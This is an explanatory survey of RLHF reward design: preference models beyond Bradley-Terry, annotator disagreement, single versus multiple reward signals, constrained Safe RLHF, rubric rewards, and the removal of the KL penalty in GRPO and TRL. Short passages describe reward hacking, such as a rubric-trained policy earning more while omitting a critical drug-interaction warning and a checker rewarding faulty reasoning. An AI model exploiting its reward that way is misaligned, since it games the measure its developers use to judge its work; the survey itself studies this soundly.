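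In practice, Munos and colleagues trained the policy against a blend of itself and its starting model, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. They gave up the Bradley-Terry model and the scalar reward but kept the KL penalty. On summaries of Reddit posts, with Google's PaLM 2 as the judge, their best version beat an RLHF baseline 60% of the time. A version trained only against itself won 49% of the time, and one trained only against the starting model won 15%. They cautioned that the comparison was not entirely fair, since RLHF relied on a different learned model, and said they did not mean to show that either method was superior. They also did not test whether the preferences in this task contained cycles, so the gain may have come from something other than handling cycles. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the results of a later version of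 the method as competitive.

A preference model that reads two responses at a time is expensive to use with many candidates. To compare 100 responses with one another, it needs 4,950 evaluations, while a reward model needs 100. Its verdict can also depend on which response comes first. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, solved both problems with a general preference model. In its simplest form, the model gives each response two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and predicts

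$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma(a_1 b_2 - b_1 a_2).$$

If $b$ is 1 for every response, this is the Bradley-Terry model with $a$ as the score. If the pairs for three responses are instead evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1, each response beats the next 70% of the time, so the preferences form a cycle. Using more numbers per response allows more complicated patterns. The model still uses the logistic curve and differs from Bradley-Terry only in replacing the single score with several numbers.

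Zhang and colleagues built cyclic test data from UltraFeedback's separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. Their model predicted every comparison correctly, while the Bradley-Terry model predicted between 50% and 63% correctly. A model that gives each response a single score can match at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, so it could not have done much better. The result confirms that the new model can represent cycles, but the test did not measure how often they occur.

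On RewardBench, the general preference model raised the average score from 74.9 to 82.3 with a 2-billion-parameter base model and from 90.6 to 91.9 with an 8-billion-parameter one. RewardBench tests only one pair of responses per prompt, so a model can't raise its score by representing cyclic preferences. The improvement probably came from the added flexibility, and it was much smaller for the larger model.

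Zhang and colleagues trained policies with logistic and general preference models in four comparisons, covering two sizes of preference model and two training methods. After three rounds of training, the policies that used the general model won more often against GPT-4-Turbo than those that used the logistic model in all four comparisons, but less often after correction for answer length. In one comparison, the policy that used the general model had a raw win rate of 41.5%, compared with 38.6% for the other policy, but its corrected rate was 39.0%, compared with 40.4%, and its answers were 65% longer.

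Their training method also loses some of what the model can express, because it averages a response's results against a sample of other responses into a single number. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the dimensions separate during online training. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) splits preferences into a part that a single score can represent and a cyclic remainder.

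### Merging people who disagree

Disagreement among annotators is common, though cycles may be rare. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies "hidden context", its term for anything that influences a judgment but is not part of the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity. In a hypothetical example from the paper, a chatbot that advises students on college admissions learns from its customers' preferences. Most of the customers are well off and don't want to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. The chatbot learns to mention the grants less, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need them.

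Suppose 51% of annotators mildly prefer answer A and 49% strongly prefer answer B. On a common scale, the majority values A at 0.6 and B at 0.5, while the minority values A at 0 and B at 1. The average value is 0.31 for A and 0.75 for B. But if everyone always picks the answer they prefer, A wins 51% of the comparisons, and the Bradley-Terry model gives A a reward 0.04 higher than B's. With a KL penalty coefficient of β = 0.02 and a reference policy that finds both answers equally likely, the optimal policy produces A 88% of the time. If the annotators had rated the answers on the common scale instead, least-squares regression would have favored B because it recovers the average value, as Siththaranjan and colleagues proved.

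Comparisons can show how strongly people feel only if people with weak preferences choose less consistently. If each annotator in the example follows the logistic curve, the majority, whose preference is worth 0.1 points, picks A 52.5% of the time, and the minority, whose preference is worth a full point, picks B 73% of the time. B then wins 60% of all comparisons, and the standard method correctly ranks B above A. The method fails when people with mild preferences choose as consistently as everyone else.

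With more than two responses, the result also depends on the alternatives. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, if all pairs are equally likely to come up, the Bradley-Terry model ranks responses by their average share of wins, which voting theorists call the Borda count. This follows from a property of Zermelo's solution that Glickman pointed out. At the best fit, each response's expected number of wins equals its actual number. A response with a higher score has more expected wins, so ranking by score is the same as ranking by wins.

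If a 51% majority ranks three answers A, B, C and the minority ranks them B, C, A, then A wins 51% of its comparisons with each of the others. B wins 49% of its comparisons with A but all of those with C, so it comes first with an average of 74.5%. Adding C has revealed how much the minority dislikes A. If the third answer is instead a slightly worse version of A, which everyone ranks just below it, A comes first because it wins 75.5% of its comparisons on average and B wins only 49%. Everyone's preference between A and B is the same in both cases, so their order depends on which other answers the language model happened to generate.

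The classifier that Sun and colleagues proposed estimates the same share of wins. With unlimited data and random pairs, it would rank the answers exactly as the Bradley-Terry model does, so switching to it would not change how training treats disagreement.

Borda counts also fail some standard tests of a voting rule. In the example with A, B and C, B wins even though a majority prefers A to each of the others. Many theorists think an option that beats every other in this way should always win. A's supporters can also change the result by falsely ranking B last, which lowers B's average to 49% and lets A win with 51%. Siththaranjan and colleagues used results from voting theory to show that annotators can have an incentive to misreport their preferences like this. This matters mainly when annotators care about the outcome, as users of a product might.

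*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, barring ties, a score can agree with the majority on every pair of answers only if the majority's preferences contain no cycle. If many people ranked three answers at random, the chance of a majority cycle would be about 9%, and it would rise with more answers. Real annotators agree on many things, such as that gibberish is bad, so these figures don't estimate how often cycles occur in practice.

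Theorists measure how bad such failures are by distortion, the highest achievable average value divided by the average value achieved. In the 51–49 example, a policy that always writes A has a distortion of 2.4. If the majority valued A at 0.01 and B at 0, the distortion would be 96, and it grows without limit as the majority's preference weakens. This is a worst-case calculation about values that nobody observes. To estimate an actual model's distortion, researchers would need to know how strongly people feel, on a scale comparable between people.

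Other losses can't recover information that the pairs don't contain. Suppose half of the annotators rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly, as it also would if half ranked them A, C, B and the other half B, C, A. In the first population B is a compromise that nobody ranks last, and in the second the compromise is C. Yet the two populations would give a Bradley-Terry model, a classifier and a general preference model the same training data. Telling them apart would require recording which judgments came from the same person.

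The standard method is a reasonable choice here because a chatbot that gives everyone the same default answer has to settle disagreements somehow, and a developer may want an average. The Borda count favors answers that do well against a wide range of alternatives, and in the example with A, B and C it picked the answer with the higher average value. Maximizing average value directly would require comparing the strength of different people's preferences, which is a matter of judgment that Harsanyi's theorem left open. Where annotators largely agree, all these rules give the same result.

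How often annotators agree depends partly on how developers prepare the data. In HelpSteer2-Preference, agreement between annotators was initially 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar judgments of each pair, removed the 10% of tasks on which even these differed widely, and excluded the 22% of samples whose average rounded to no preference. Agreement rose to 0.88. This filtering is sensible if disagreement is mostly error, but it also removes many cases in which people want different things. RewardBench has one correct choice per prompt, so it doesn't test those cases either, and a reward model that handled disagreement better would not score higher for it.

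## Attempts to replace the single-number reward, 2021–2026

Some preference models give each response several numbers so that they can represent cycles. More often, researchers want several numbers because a response has several qualities. A response about a medicine can be accurate but hard to follow, or friendly but dangerous, and a single score doesn't show which. Since 2021 researchers have debated whether a single number can express every goal, and have built reward systems that measure several qualities separately. Nearly all of these systems combine the measurements into one number before updating the language model.

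### The reward hypothesis

In 2004 Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be thought of as maximizing the expected sum of a single numerical signal. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which Sutton co-authored, went further and suggested that intelligence itself, including perception, language and social skill, could arise from maximizing a reward in a rich enough environment. A squirrel that only wants to avoid hunger still has to recognize nuts, remember where it hid them and mislead rivals about the location. AlphaZero received +1 for a win at Go and −1 for a loss, and it learned openings and tactics that earlier researchers had treated as separate problems. According to the paper, a single reward could also cover several aims through "weighted combinations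 of objectives".

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* that such weighted combinations exclude some reasonable trade-offs. They also thought the approach dangerous. Silver and colleagues had imagined an agent that earns a point for each round pebble it collects and eventually founds a company to collect more. Vamplew and colleagues likened this agent to the superintelligent machine in a well-known thought experiment, which uses up the world's resources to make paperclips. They wanted agents to track each objective separately, so that people could see which trade-off an agent had made and change it when priorities changed.

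Vamplew and colleagues' evidence from biology is less convincing. Animals have separate drives for food, water and company, and no single brain chemical seems to represent them all. But Vamplew and colleagues accept that one brain region may compare rewards on something like a common scale, which would still be a single score even though the weights shift as the animal gets hungry or thirsty.

### When one number is enough

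Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly what the hypothesis requires. They defined a goal as a set of preferences between lotteries over histories, where a history is everything an agent observes and does. A reward that depends only on the latest step can express such a goal if and only if the preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms and a fifth, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Under the fifth axiom, adding the same step $t$ to the front of two histories must multiply the difference in their value by a fixed factor $\gamma(t)$, between 0 and 1. The value $u$ of a history then has the form

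$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h),$$

where $h$ is the rest of the history and $r(t)$ is the reward for the first step.

The fifth axiom hardly matters for a chatbot, because RLHF treats a whole response as one action. Bowling and colleagues point out that the first four axioms are enough if the reward can depend on the entire history.

Limits on average behavior conflict with those four axioms. Suppose a developer wants the most helpful policy whose average safety score is at least zero. Policy A scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, while policy B scores 3 and −1. The developer prefers A because B breaks the limit. Now suppose that half the time each policy instead gives a very cautious reply, which scores 0 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. A's averages become 0.5 and 0.5, and B's become 1.5 and 0. Both now meet the limit, so the developer prefers B. This reversal violates the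 independence axiom, and no fixed reward can reproduce it. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example and another in which a limit violates continuity.

This debate has limited implications for scoring chatbot answers. *Reward is enough* discusses what might follow from maximizing some suitable reward, and doesn't claim that a score fitted to annotators' choices is suitable. For some goals, the reward hypothesis is trivially true. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) notes that if the goal is to reproduce one specific behavior, one can give +1 for each action that matches it and −1 for any other. That doesn't help a developer who doesn't yet know which answers are good.

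The objections to scalar rewards also apply to fewer cases than they seem to. Any ranking of a finite set of responses from best to worst can be written as scores. A scalar can represent some strict priorities, such as safety first and helpfulness second. If safety is either 0 or 1 and helpfulness runs from 0 to 10, a score of 11 times safety plus helpfulness puts every safe response above every unsafe one. Vamplew and colleagues say that a scalar cannot represent a strict priority, which is true for continuous scales.

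The difficulty returns when training maximizes an average. On this scale, a policy that is always safe and scores 2 for helpfulness averages 13, while one that is safe 95% of the time and scores 9 averages 19.45. Raising the safety weight to 1,000 reverses that result, but a policy that is safe 99.9% of the time and scores 9 would still average 1,008, compared with 1,002 for the always-safe policy. With any finite weight, a more helpful policy can score higher than an always-safe one if its risk of harm is small enough.

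### What a weighted sum can lose

Suppose a reward system scores three responses for accuracy and kindness. The first gets (9, 1), the second (1, 9) and the third (4, 4). No response dominates the third, meaning that neither of the others is at least as good on both qualities. With weight $w$ on accuracy and $1-w$ on kindness, the totals are

$$1 + 8w, \qquad 9 - 8w, \qquad 4.$$

The first two totals always add up to 10, so at least one is 5 or more, and the third response never wins. If it had scored (6, 6), it would have won at every weight between 0.375 and 0.625. Vamplew and colleagues explain that, in general, a weighted sum cannot select trade-offs that lie where the curve of best available trade-offs bends inward.

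Multiplying the two scores gives 9, 9 and 16, and taking the lower of the two gives 1, 1 and 4, so either rule would select the third response. Both rules still produce a single number, so the example is an argument against adding, and only indirectly against scalar rewards. Whether adding is a mistake here depends on what the developer cares about. A policy that alternates between the first two responses averages (5, 5), which is higher on both scores than the third response, but each user would receive a single answer that is either unkind or inaccurate.

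### Two reward models in Llama 2

The simplest alternative to a single reward score is to use two. For the chat models described in *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's researchers collected more than 1.4 million comparisons and trained one reward model mainly for helpfulness and another mainly for safety. They used separate models because the two qualities sometimes conflict and a single model might not score both well.

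On held-out safety comparisons, the safety model agreed with annotators 64.5% of the time and the helpfulness model 62.8%. The helpfulness model was also trained on some safety data, so the small gap suggests that one model can learn a good deal about both qualities. The safety model had a larger advantage where annotators had called one response significantly better, misjudging 5.7% of those pairs compared with 10.1% for the helpfulness model. On helpfulness comparisons, the helpfulness model led by seven percentage points. These figures support using separate models to judge responses, but they don't show whether two models produced a better chatbot than one would have.

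For reinforcement learning with PPO, the researchers merged the safety score $R_s$ and the helpfulness score $R_h$ by a rule:

$$R = \begin{cases} R_s & \text{if the prompt is flagged as risky, or } R_s < 0.15,\\ R_h & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In a test on Meta's safety data, 89% of the responses below the 0.15 threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of all unsafe responses. The researchers then rescaled the reward to balance it against the usual KL penalty.

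Unlike a weighted sum, this rule doesn't let helpfulness make up for a very low safety score. But it compares scores from two models as if they shared a scale. On an ordinary prompt, an unsafe response with a safety score of 0.14 gets a reward of 0.14, while a safe but useless one with a helpfulness score of 0.05 gets 0.05. The newsletter Interconnects pointed out cases where the two models' scores differ sharply, and said the method needed more work.

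### More attributes, and policies mixed afterwards

Other systems score more qualities separately. In 2023 Zeqiu Wu and colleagues trained separate reward models to detect irrelevant passages, factual errors and missing information in long answers. They attached each score to the part of the answer it concerned, so a false sentence could lower the reward at that sentence. Multi-attribute reward models instead predict several ratings for a whole answer, such as correctness, coherence and verbosity. In both cases, developers usually combine the scores in a weighted sum.

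Developers of search agents, which look for documents before they answer a question, combine rewards in the same way. In *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), the answer earns an F1 score, which measures its overlap with the correct answer from 0 to 1, and some of the training runs add a bonus for finding useful documents:

$$R = \text{F1} + 0.25 \times \text{retrieval progress}.$$

Retrieval progress also runs from 0 to 1, so a perfect answer always beats a completely wrong one. The bonus can change the order of answers that are closer together. An answer with an F1 of 0.5 and perfect retrieval earns 0.75, more than an answer with an F1 of 0.7 and no useful documents. The researchers tested several weights on 3,840 saved search attempts to see how often each would reverse the order in this way, and did not use evaluation scores to choose among them. This is more careful than picking a weight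 by habit, but a low rate of reversals doesn't show that the remaining reversals are improvements. The bonus also gives the model something to learn from when all its attempts at a question get the same answer score.

Also in 2023, Alexandre Ramé and colleagues found a way to postpone the trade-off between rewards until after training. They trained several copies of one starting model, each on a different reward, and averaged the copies' network weights. A developer can try many proportions in the average without retraining, which is useful when users want different things. But each copy still learns from a single number, and someone must still choose the proportions.

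### A safety budget

Constrained training puts a limit on one objective instead of giving it a weight. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked annotators which of two responses was more helpful and, separately, which was less harmful. Annotators also labeled each response safe or unsafe after checking it against 14 categories of harm. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness comparisons and a cost model on the harm comparisons, both with the Bradley-Terry loss. For the cost model, they also treated each safety label as a comparison with an imaginary borderline response whose cost is zero, so a cost above zero means that a response is probably unsafe.

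Ideally every response would cost less than zero, but reinforcement learning can't easily enforce that. The researchers limited the average cost instead. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) writes the problem, with a budget $d$, as

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le d,$$

and the function that training actually uses as

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) - \lambda\,(c(x,y) - d)\big].$$

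The multiplier λ rises while the average cost is above its limit and falls while it is below, much as Ziegler and colleagues' controller adjusted β to keep the KL divergence near its target.

At any point in training, a response's score is therefore $r - \lambda c$, plus a constant. Suppose one response has a reward of 2 and a cost of 1, and another has a reward of 0.5 and a cost of −1. At λ = 0.5, the first scores 1.5 and the second scores 1. Raising λ to 1 reverses the ranking, because the first then scores 1 and the second 1.5.

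Dai and colleagues applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, a small open model, and collected new prompts and labels each time. Human judges labeled 53.08% of the original model's responses to the test prompts as harmful, and 2.45% of the final model's. They also found the final model considerably more helpful. Those gains reflect three rounds of new data as well as the constraint, so two narrower comparisons are more informative.

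The first comparison tested separate questions about helpfulness and safety against a single question about overall preference. Annotators agreed with one another 69.0% of the time about helpfulness and 66.5% about safety, but only 61.7% about overall preference. Training on overall preferences made the model more helpful but improved its safety much less than Safe RLHF did. The second comparison kept the reward and cost models but fixed the weight on cost at one of seven values between 0.01 and 100. Very low and very high weights improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but GPT-4, which judged this comparison, still rated them below the adjustable multiplier.

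In theory, a fixed weight could have done as well. With a KL penalty, the best policy within the budget is proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{(r - \lambda^* c)/\beta},$$

where $\lambda^*$ is the multiplier at the solution. A developer who fixed the weight at $\lambda^*$ from the start would be aiming for the same policy. The seven values may simply have missed it, since the researchers tried nothing between 2 and 5, for example. This doesn't contradict the argument that no fixed reward can express a limit, because $\lambda^*$ depends on the prompts and the reference policy. If the prompts become riskier, the right weight changes while the budget stays the same. The practical advantage of a budget is that a developer may find it easier to say how much harm is tolerable than how much helpfulness a unit of harm is worth.

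A limit on average cost still allows individual responses with high costs, since nine responses with a cost of −1 can offset one with a cost of 9. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this kind of limit an expected safety constraint, to distinguish it from a requirement on individual responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds that Safe RLHF does not guarantee any particular probability that the trained model will stay within even the average limit, and proposes a method that does. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model is generating a response, without changing the model's weights.

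### Written critiques

A generative reward model is a language model that writes an assessment of two responses before it picks one. It can mention an error, praise the structure and explain which matters more. The training that follows normally uses only the final verdict or score, so the written assessment usually doesn't remove the limits of a single-number reward.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, tested whether a model's verdict reflects its critique. They compared several models' critiques with human critiques of the same responses. Even when Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right response, its critique was flawed 26% of the time. The figure was 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for an open reward model with 7 billion parameters. Some of the flawed critiques contained errors, and others focused on trivial faults and missed the important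 one. On mathematics problems, by contrast, right answers rarely came with bad reasoning. A guess between two responses is right half the time, but a guess at a numerical answer is almost always wrong.

The share of flawed critiques is only as reliable as the language model that compared them with the human ones. On 49 critiques that the researchers had labeled themselves, the best versions of this comparison were right a little over 90% of the time.

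As a remedy, the researchers at Alibaba rewarded good critiques directly while training a generative reward model. A wrong verdict earned 0, and a right one earned 1 plus a bonus of up to 1 if the critique's main points matched those of the human critique. For two open models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, this produced better judges than rewarding the verdict alone. To cover examples without a human critique, Wang and colleagues trained another model to predict the reward. The critique is therefore still converted to a number when the judge is trained, and the judge's verdict is converted to a number when the judge is used to train a chatbot.

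### Rubrics

By 2025 developers were also training models with rubrics, which are checklists written for individual prompts. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific prompts, guided by reference answers. Each criterion was essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, using GPT-4o-mini to judge its responses.

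They turned the rubric into a reward in two ways. In the explicit version, the judge checked each criterion separately, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that the response met:

$$R = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j},$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 if not. Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, pitfalls 0.9, important criteria 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. In the implicit version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave the response a single rating from 1 to 10.

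The implicit version did better overall. In one experiment on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, models trained on different rewards scored as follows on 1,000 held-out prompts.

| Reward during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Judge's rating, with a rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
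| Judge's rating, with a human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Judge's rating, with a rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The rubric evidently helped by specifying what the judge should look for. Scoring each criterion separately brought no further benefit, and Gunjal and colleagues found that fixed weights could be brittle. HealthBench also favors models trained on rubrics, because it uses rubrics itself and GPT-4o-mini was again the judge. But the method also improved accuracy on difficult multiple-choice science questions, which don't have this overlap, by up to 7% in relative terms.

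The weighted sum has the fault Vamplew and colleagues had described in general terms. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) explains that a response can miss a critical criterion and recover the lost reward by meeting easier ones. Suppose a rubric for a question about two medicines has five criteria: warning of a dangerous interaction (weight 1.0), advising a call to a doctor (0.7), stating the usual dose (0.7), being clear (0.3) and being polite (0.3). A response that meets only the first two earns 1.7 out of 3, or 0.57. A response that meets all but the first earns 2.0 out of 3, or 0.67, despite omitting the warning.

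One alternative in the same paper is to group criteria and give credit only when a response meets every criterion in the group. If the warning and the advice form one item worth 1.7, the first response still earns 0.57, but the second drops to 0.43. Choosing the groups requires another judgment, and a response that meets only part of a group gets no credit for that part.

Later in 2026, *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) distinguished how much each criterion should count from how its score should enter the total, two decisions that a simple weighted sum merges. Developers can set the weights by hand, learn them from preferences or adapt them during training, and combine any of these approaches with a nonlinear formula. The paper describes rubric rewards as easier to interpret and less prone to overoptimization than a single overall preference score. But *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based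 Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the combined reward as a proxy for quality, which a policy can exploit. All of these methods give the training algorithm one number per response.

### Why the number comes back

Policy gradient algorithms need that number. In its basic form, the update to the network's weights θ is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[A(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big],$$

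where $A$ is the advantage, which says how much better the response did than expected, and the gradient on the right is the change that makes the response more likely. One response offers only one such direction, so a single number, positive or negative, specifies everything there is to decide.

Gunjal and colleagues used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes several responses to a prompt. The advantage of each response is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four responses receive rewards of 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3, their advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. One of the middle two may be accurate but rude and the other kind but wrong, but because both have an advantage of zero, this difference has no effect on training.

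Calculating a separate advantage for each quality doesn't avoid this. If $A_k$ is the advantage for quality $k$ and $w_k$ its weight, then

$$\sum_k w_k\, \mathbb{E}\big[A_k \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_k w_k A_k\Big) \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\Big].$$

*Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends Safe RLHF to models that also process images, calculates one loss from the reward and another from the cost, and divides both by $1+\lambda$. Apart from PPO's clipping, this is equivalent to using the advantage $(A_r - \lambda A_c)/(1+\lambda)$. For a response with a reward advantage of 1 and a cost advantage of 0.5, the result is 0.25 at λ = 1, which makes the response more likely, and −0.125 at λ = 3, which makes it less likely.

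Pareto methods are designed to find an update that improves every quality, or at least harms none. They commonly recalculate the weights at each step, which again produces a weighted advantage. Scoring parts of an answer separately, as Wu and colleagues did, lets the advantage vary between tokens, but each token still gets a single number.

Other kinds of training don't need a number at all. For the first versions of the Llama 2 chat models, Meta's researchers sampled several responses, picked the best and trained the model to imitate it. They used the reward score to pick, but this method only requires some way to choose the best response. A developer could discard every unsafe response and keep the most helpful of the rest, without deciding how much helpfulness would compensate for a unit of harm. Policy gradient methods have the advantage of using bad responses as well as good ones, but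 they require a score for how good or bad each one was.

### Preferences as a stand-in for values

Some critics object to basing the reward on preferences, whether it is one number or several. In the 2024 paper *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences represent values poorly. A choice between two answers doesn't record the reasons for it. An annotator who prefers a blunt answer may value honesty or may just be in a hurry, and those reasons would favor different answers to the next question. Utility theory also doesn't determine which preferences are acceptable. The paper proposes that an AI system should instead follow standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards.

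Lambert and colleagues also report that some behavioral economists suspect preferences are a tool for summarizing habits, social norms, duties and legal limits more than a record of what people value.

A second part of the objection is that some values may have no common scale. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses happiness and justice as an example. If people cannot compare the two, they violate the completeness axiom. This differs from indifference. If one option improves slightly, an indifferent person should choose it, while someone who can't compare the options may remain undecided. Savage's boy, who still could not choose between a pony and a bicycle after the dealer added a speedometer, seems unable to compare them. A reward model cannot represent this, because its scores must either rank one option above the other or tie them.

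The main reply is that developers have to make some trade-off somewhere. A chatbot has to respond to a question somehow, even if only by refusing, and training has to make that response more or less likely. Replacing preferences with standards doesn't remove the problem, because an assistant's duties to be honest and to be kind can also conflict. If developers write the standards as a rubric and train on it, they get a weighted sum again.

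This reply shows that each case needs a decision, but not that one exchange rate between values should apply to every case or that annotators' quick choices should set it. Vamplew and colleagues add that the engineers who build a system are usually neither ethicists nor lawyers and may not be responsible for how others use it, so other people should make these decisions and need a clear account of the available trade-offs. Those people can examine and change a safety budget or a list of weighted criteria, whereas the trade-offs in a single learned score are hidden in a neural network's parameters.

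## Dropping the KL penalty in reasoning and agent training, 2024–2026

Reasoning models learn largely from verifiable rewards. A program checks a mathematical answer or runs tests on code, and the response earns 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. The reward is still a single number, but no preference model produces it, so the Bradley-Terry formula is not used. Developers initially kept the KL penalty in this kind of training, but many removed it in 2025.

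### The penalty in GRPO

DeepSeek introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). PPO trains a second network to predict how well a response will do. GRPO saves memory by instead comparing each response with others to the same prompt. DeepSeek kept the KL penalty, with β set to 0.04, but moved it from the reward to a separate term in the loss so that it wouldn't enter the advantage calculation. The rewards came from a learned model, so the researchers had the usual reason to limit drift.

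The move made the relative strength of a given β vary by question. GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If four of eight responses are correct, the advantages are 1 and −1, a gap of 2. If only one is correct, they are 2.65 and −0.38, a gap of 3.02 for the same one-point difference in reward. GRPO does not rescale the KL term to match, so the same β gives a relatively weaker penalty on questions the model nearly always gets wrong or nearly always gets right.

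DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1, released in January 2025, with rule-based rewards and a much smaller KL coefficient (0.001, according to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*).

### Reasons for removing it

In March 2025, researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University published DAPO, a modified version of GRPO without the KL penalty. They argued that RLHF is meant to adjust a model's behavior while keeping the model close to its starting point. A model that learns to write long chains of reasoning moves far from that point anyway, so they considered the KL penalty unnecessary.

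This argument is incomplete, because a model can drift further than an improvement requires. Suppose the starting model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts. The closest policy that always solves it writes only the correct responses, in their original proportions. Its KL divergence from the starting model is log 1,000, or 6.9 nats. If β is 0.04 and developers subtract the penalty from the reward, the penalty is 0.28 points, while the average reward rises by almost a full point. The policy still scores much higher than the starting model. But reinforcement learning doesn't move directly to this closest policy. Gao and colleagues had found that it uses far more KL than best-of-n sampling for the same gain, and penalizing the extra drift can slow learning even when the penalty would hardly change the ideal result.

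DAPO's ablations don't show what effect dropping the KL penalty had, because none of them adds or removes it. They add the method's other changes one at a time, and the score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rises from 30% to 50%.

*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) tested the KL penalty more directly. It trained Qwen2.5 base models using PPO and a simple reward for correct answers, with a KL penalty in the reward, a KL term in the loss, or neither. The version with neither did best. This is evidence that the penalty was unnecessary in this setup, though it comes from one family of models and mostly from mathematics.

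One original purpose of the KL penalty was to keep the policy near the reward model's training data. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that this purpose no longer applies when a program scores answers by comparing them with the correct ones, because the program has no training data. Removing the penalty also saves the memory and computation needed for the reference policy, a frozen copy of the model. For a model with 7 billion parameters stored at 16 bits each, the copy takes up 14 gigabytes.

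However, Ziegler and colleagues had also wanted the KL penalty to keep outputs varied and coherent, and checking the final answer does not do this. A small penalty may not do much for coherence either. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with a small KL penalty, but the model still mixed languages in its reasoning, and DeepSeek later added a separate reward for using a consistent language.

### How TRL changed its default

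TRL, Hugging Face's open-source library for this kind of training, has 3 million downloads a month, according to the company's *TRL v1.0*. The *GRPO Trainer* documentation for version 0.14.0 lists a default β of 0.04, the same value as in DeepSeekMath.

In February 2025, ingambe (2025) proposed in *GRPO*, pull request 2806 on GitHub, that TRL stop loading the reference model when a user set β to zero, since the loss then no longer depended on it.

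Quentin Gallouédec, a TRL maintainer, asked for a reference suggesting that training without the KL term could give good results. The contributor replied with a 15-minute run on eight GPUs, in which a half-billion-parameter model learned to write responses about 20 characters long. Gallouédec answered that the reward was bound to rise and that the KL term was meant to limit drift. He wanted to see a long run on a real dataset, judged by the responses themselves.

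ingambe argued that the KL term was only one of several restraints. Clipping the loss and clipping the gradient also prevent abrupt changes. When training uses each batch of responses for a single update, a second model in memory might not be worth its cost. The contributor then trained the same small model on mathematics problems, with too little computing power for a long run or for tuning the settings.

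In one response from that run, to a question about folding a square, the model made several invalid steps and then concluded that 1/2 + 2 = 3. The correct answer was 3, so the reward function's check of the final answer would have given the response full marks despite the faulty reasoning.

Another maintainer, Edward Beeching, approved the change, saying it could be useful when training data is limited and the policy is unlikely to move far. Hugging Face merged it on February 18 and left the default β at 0.04. The evidence for the change was thin, but not much was needed because it only saved memory for people who had already chosen β = 0.

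Ten days later, a user reported on GitHub that gradients had exploded in experiments with β = 0, and that raising β to 0.001 was enough to prevent this. Gallouédec had suspected that long runs might produce surprises. An edition of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* published after DAPO therefore includes a warning that β = 0 "may be numerically unstable for long training runs". It recommends DAPO's clipping value and its treatment of truncated responses, but still has a default β of 0.04.

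Hugging Face changed the default KL coefficient to zero later in 2025, by version 0.22.1. In that version's *GRPO Trainer* documentation, it explained that several recent studies, such as Open-Reasoner-Zero, had shown the KL term is "not essential for training with GRPO". It added that leaving the term out had become common practice, citing DAPO and *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*.

The maintainers had asked for evidence, and they changed the default after researchers published some. The cited studies used verifiable rewards, but TRL's GRPO trainer also accepts learned reward models, and β defaults to zero for those too. The library reports the KL divergence only when β is nonzero, so a user who accepts the default loses both the penalty and the usual measurement of how far the policy has drifted. Version 0.26.0, described in Hugging Face's *Releases*, extended the trainer to agents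 that use tools, and the same default applies to them.

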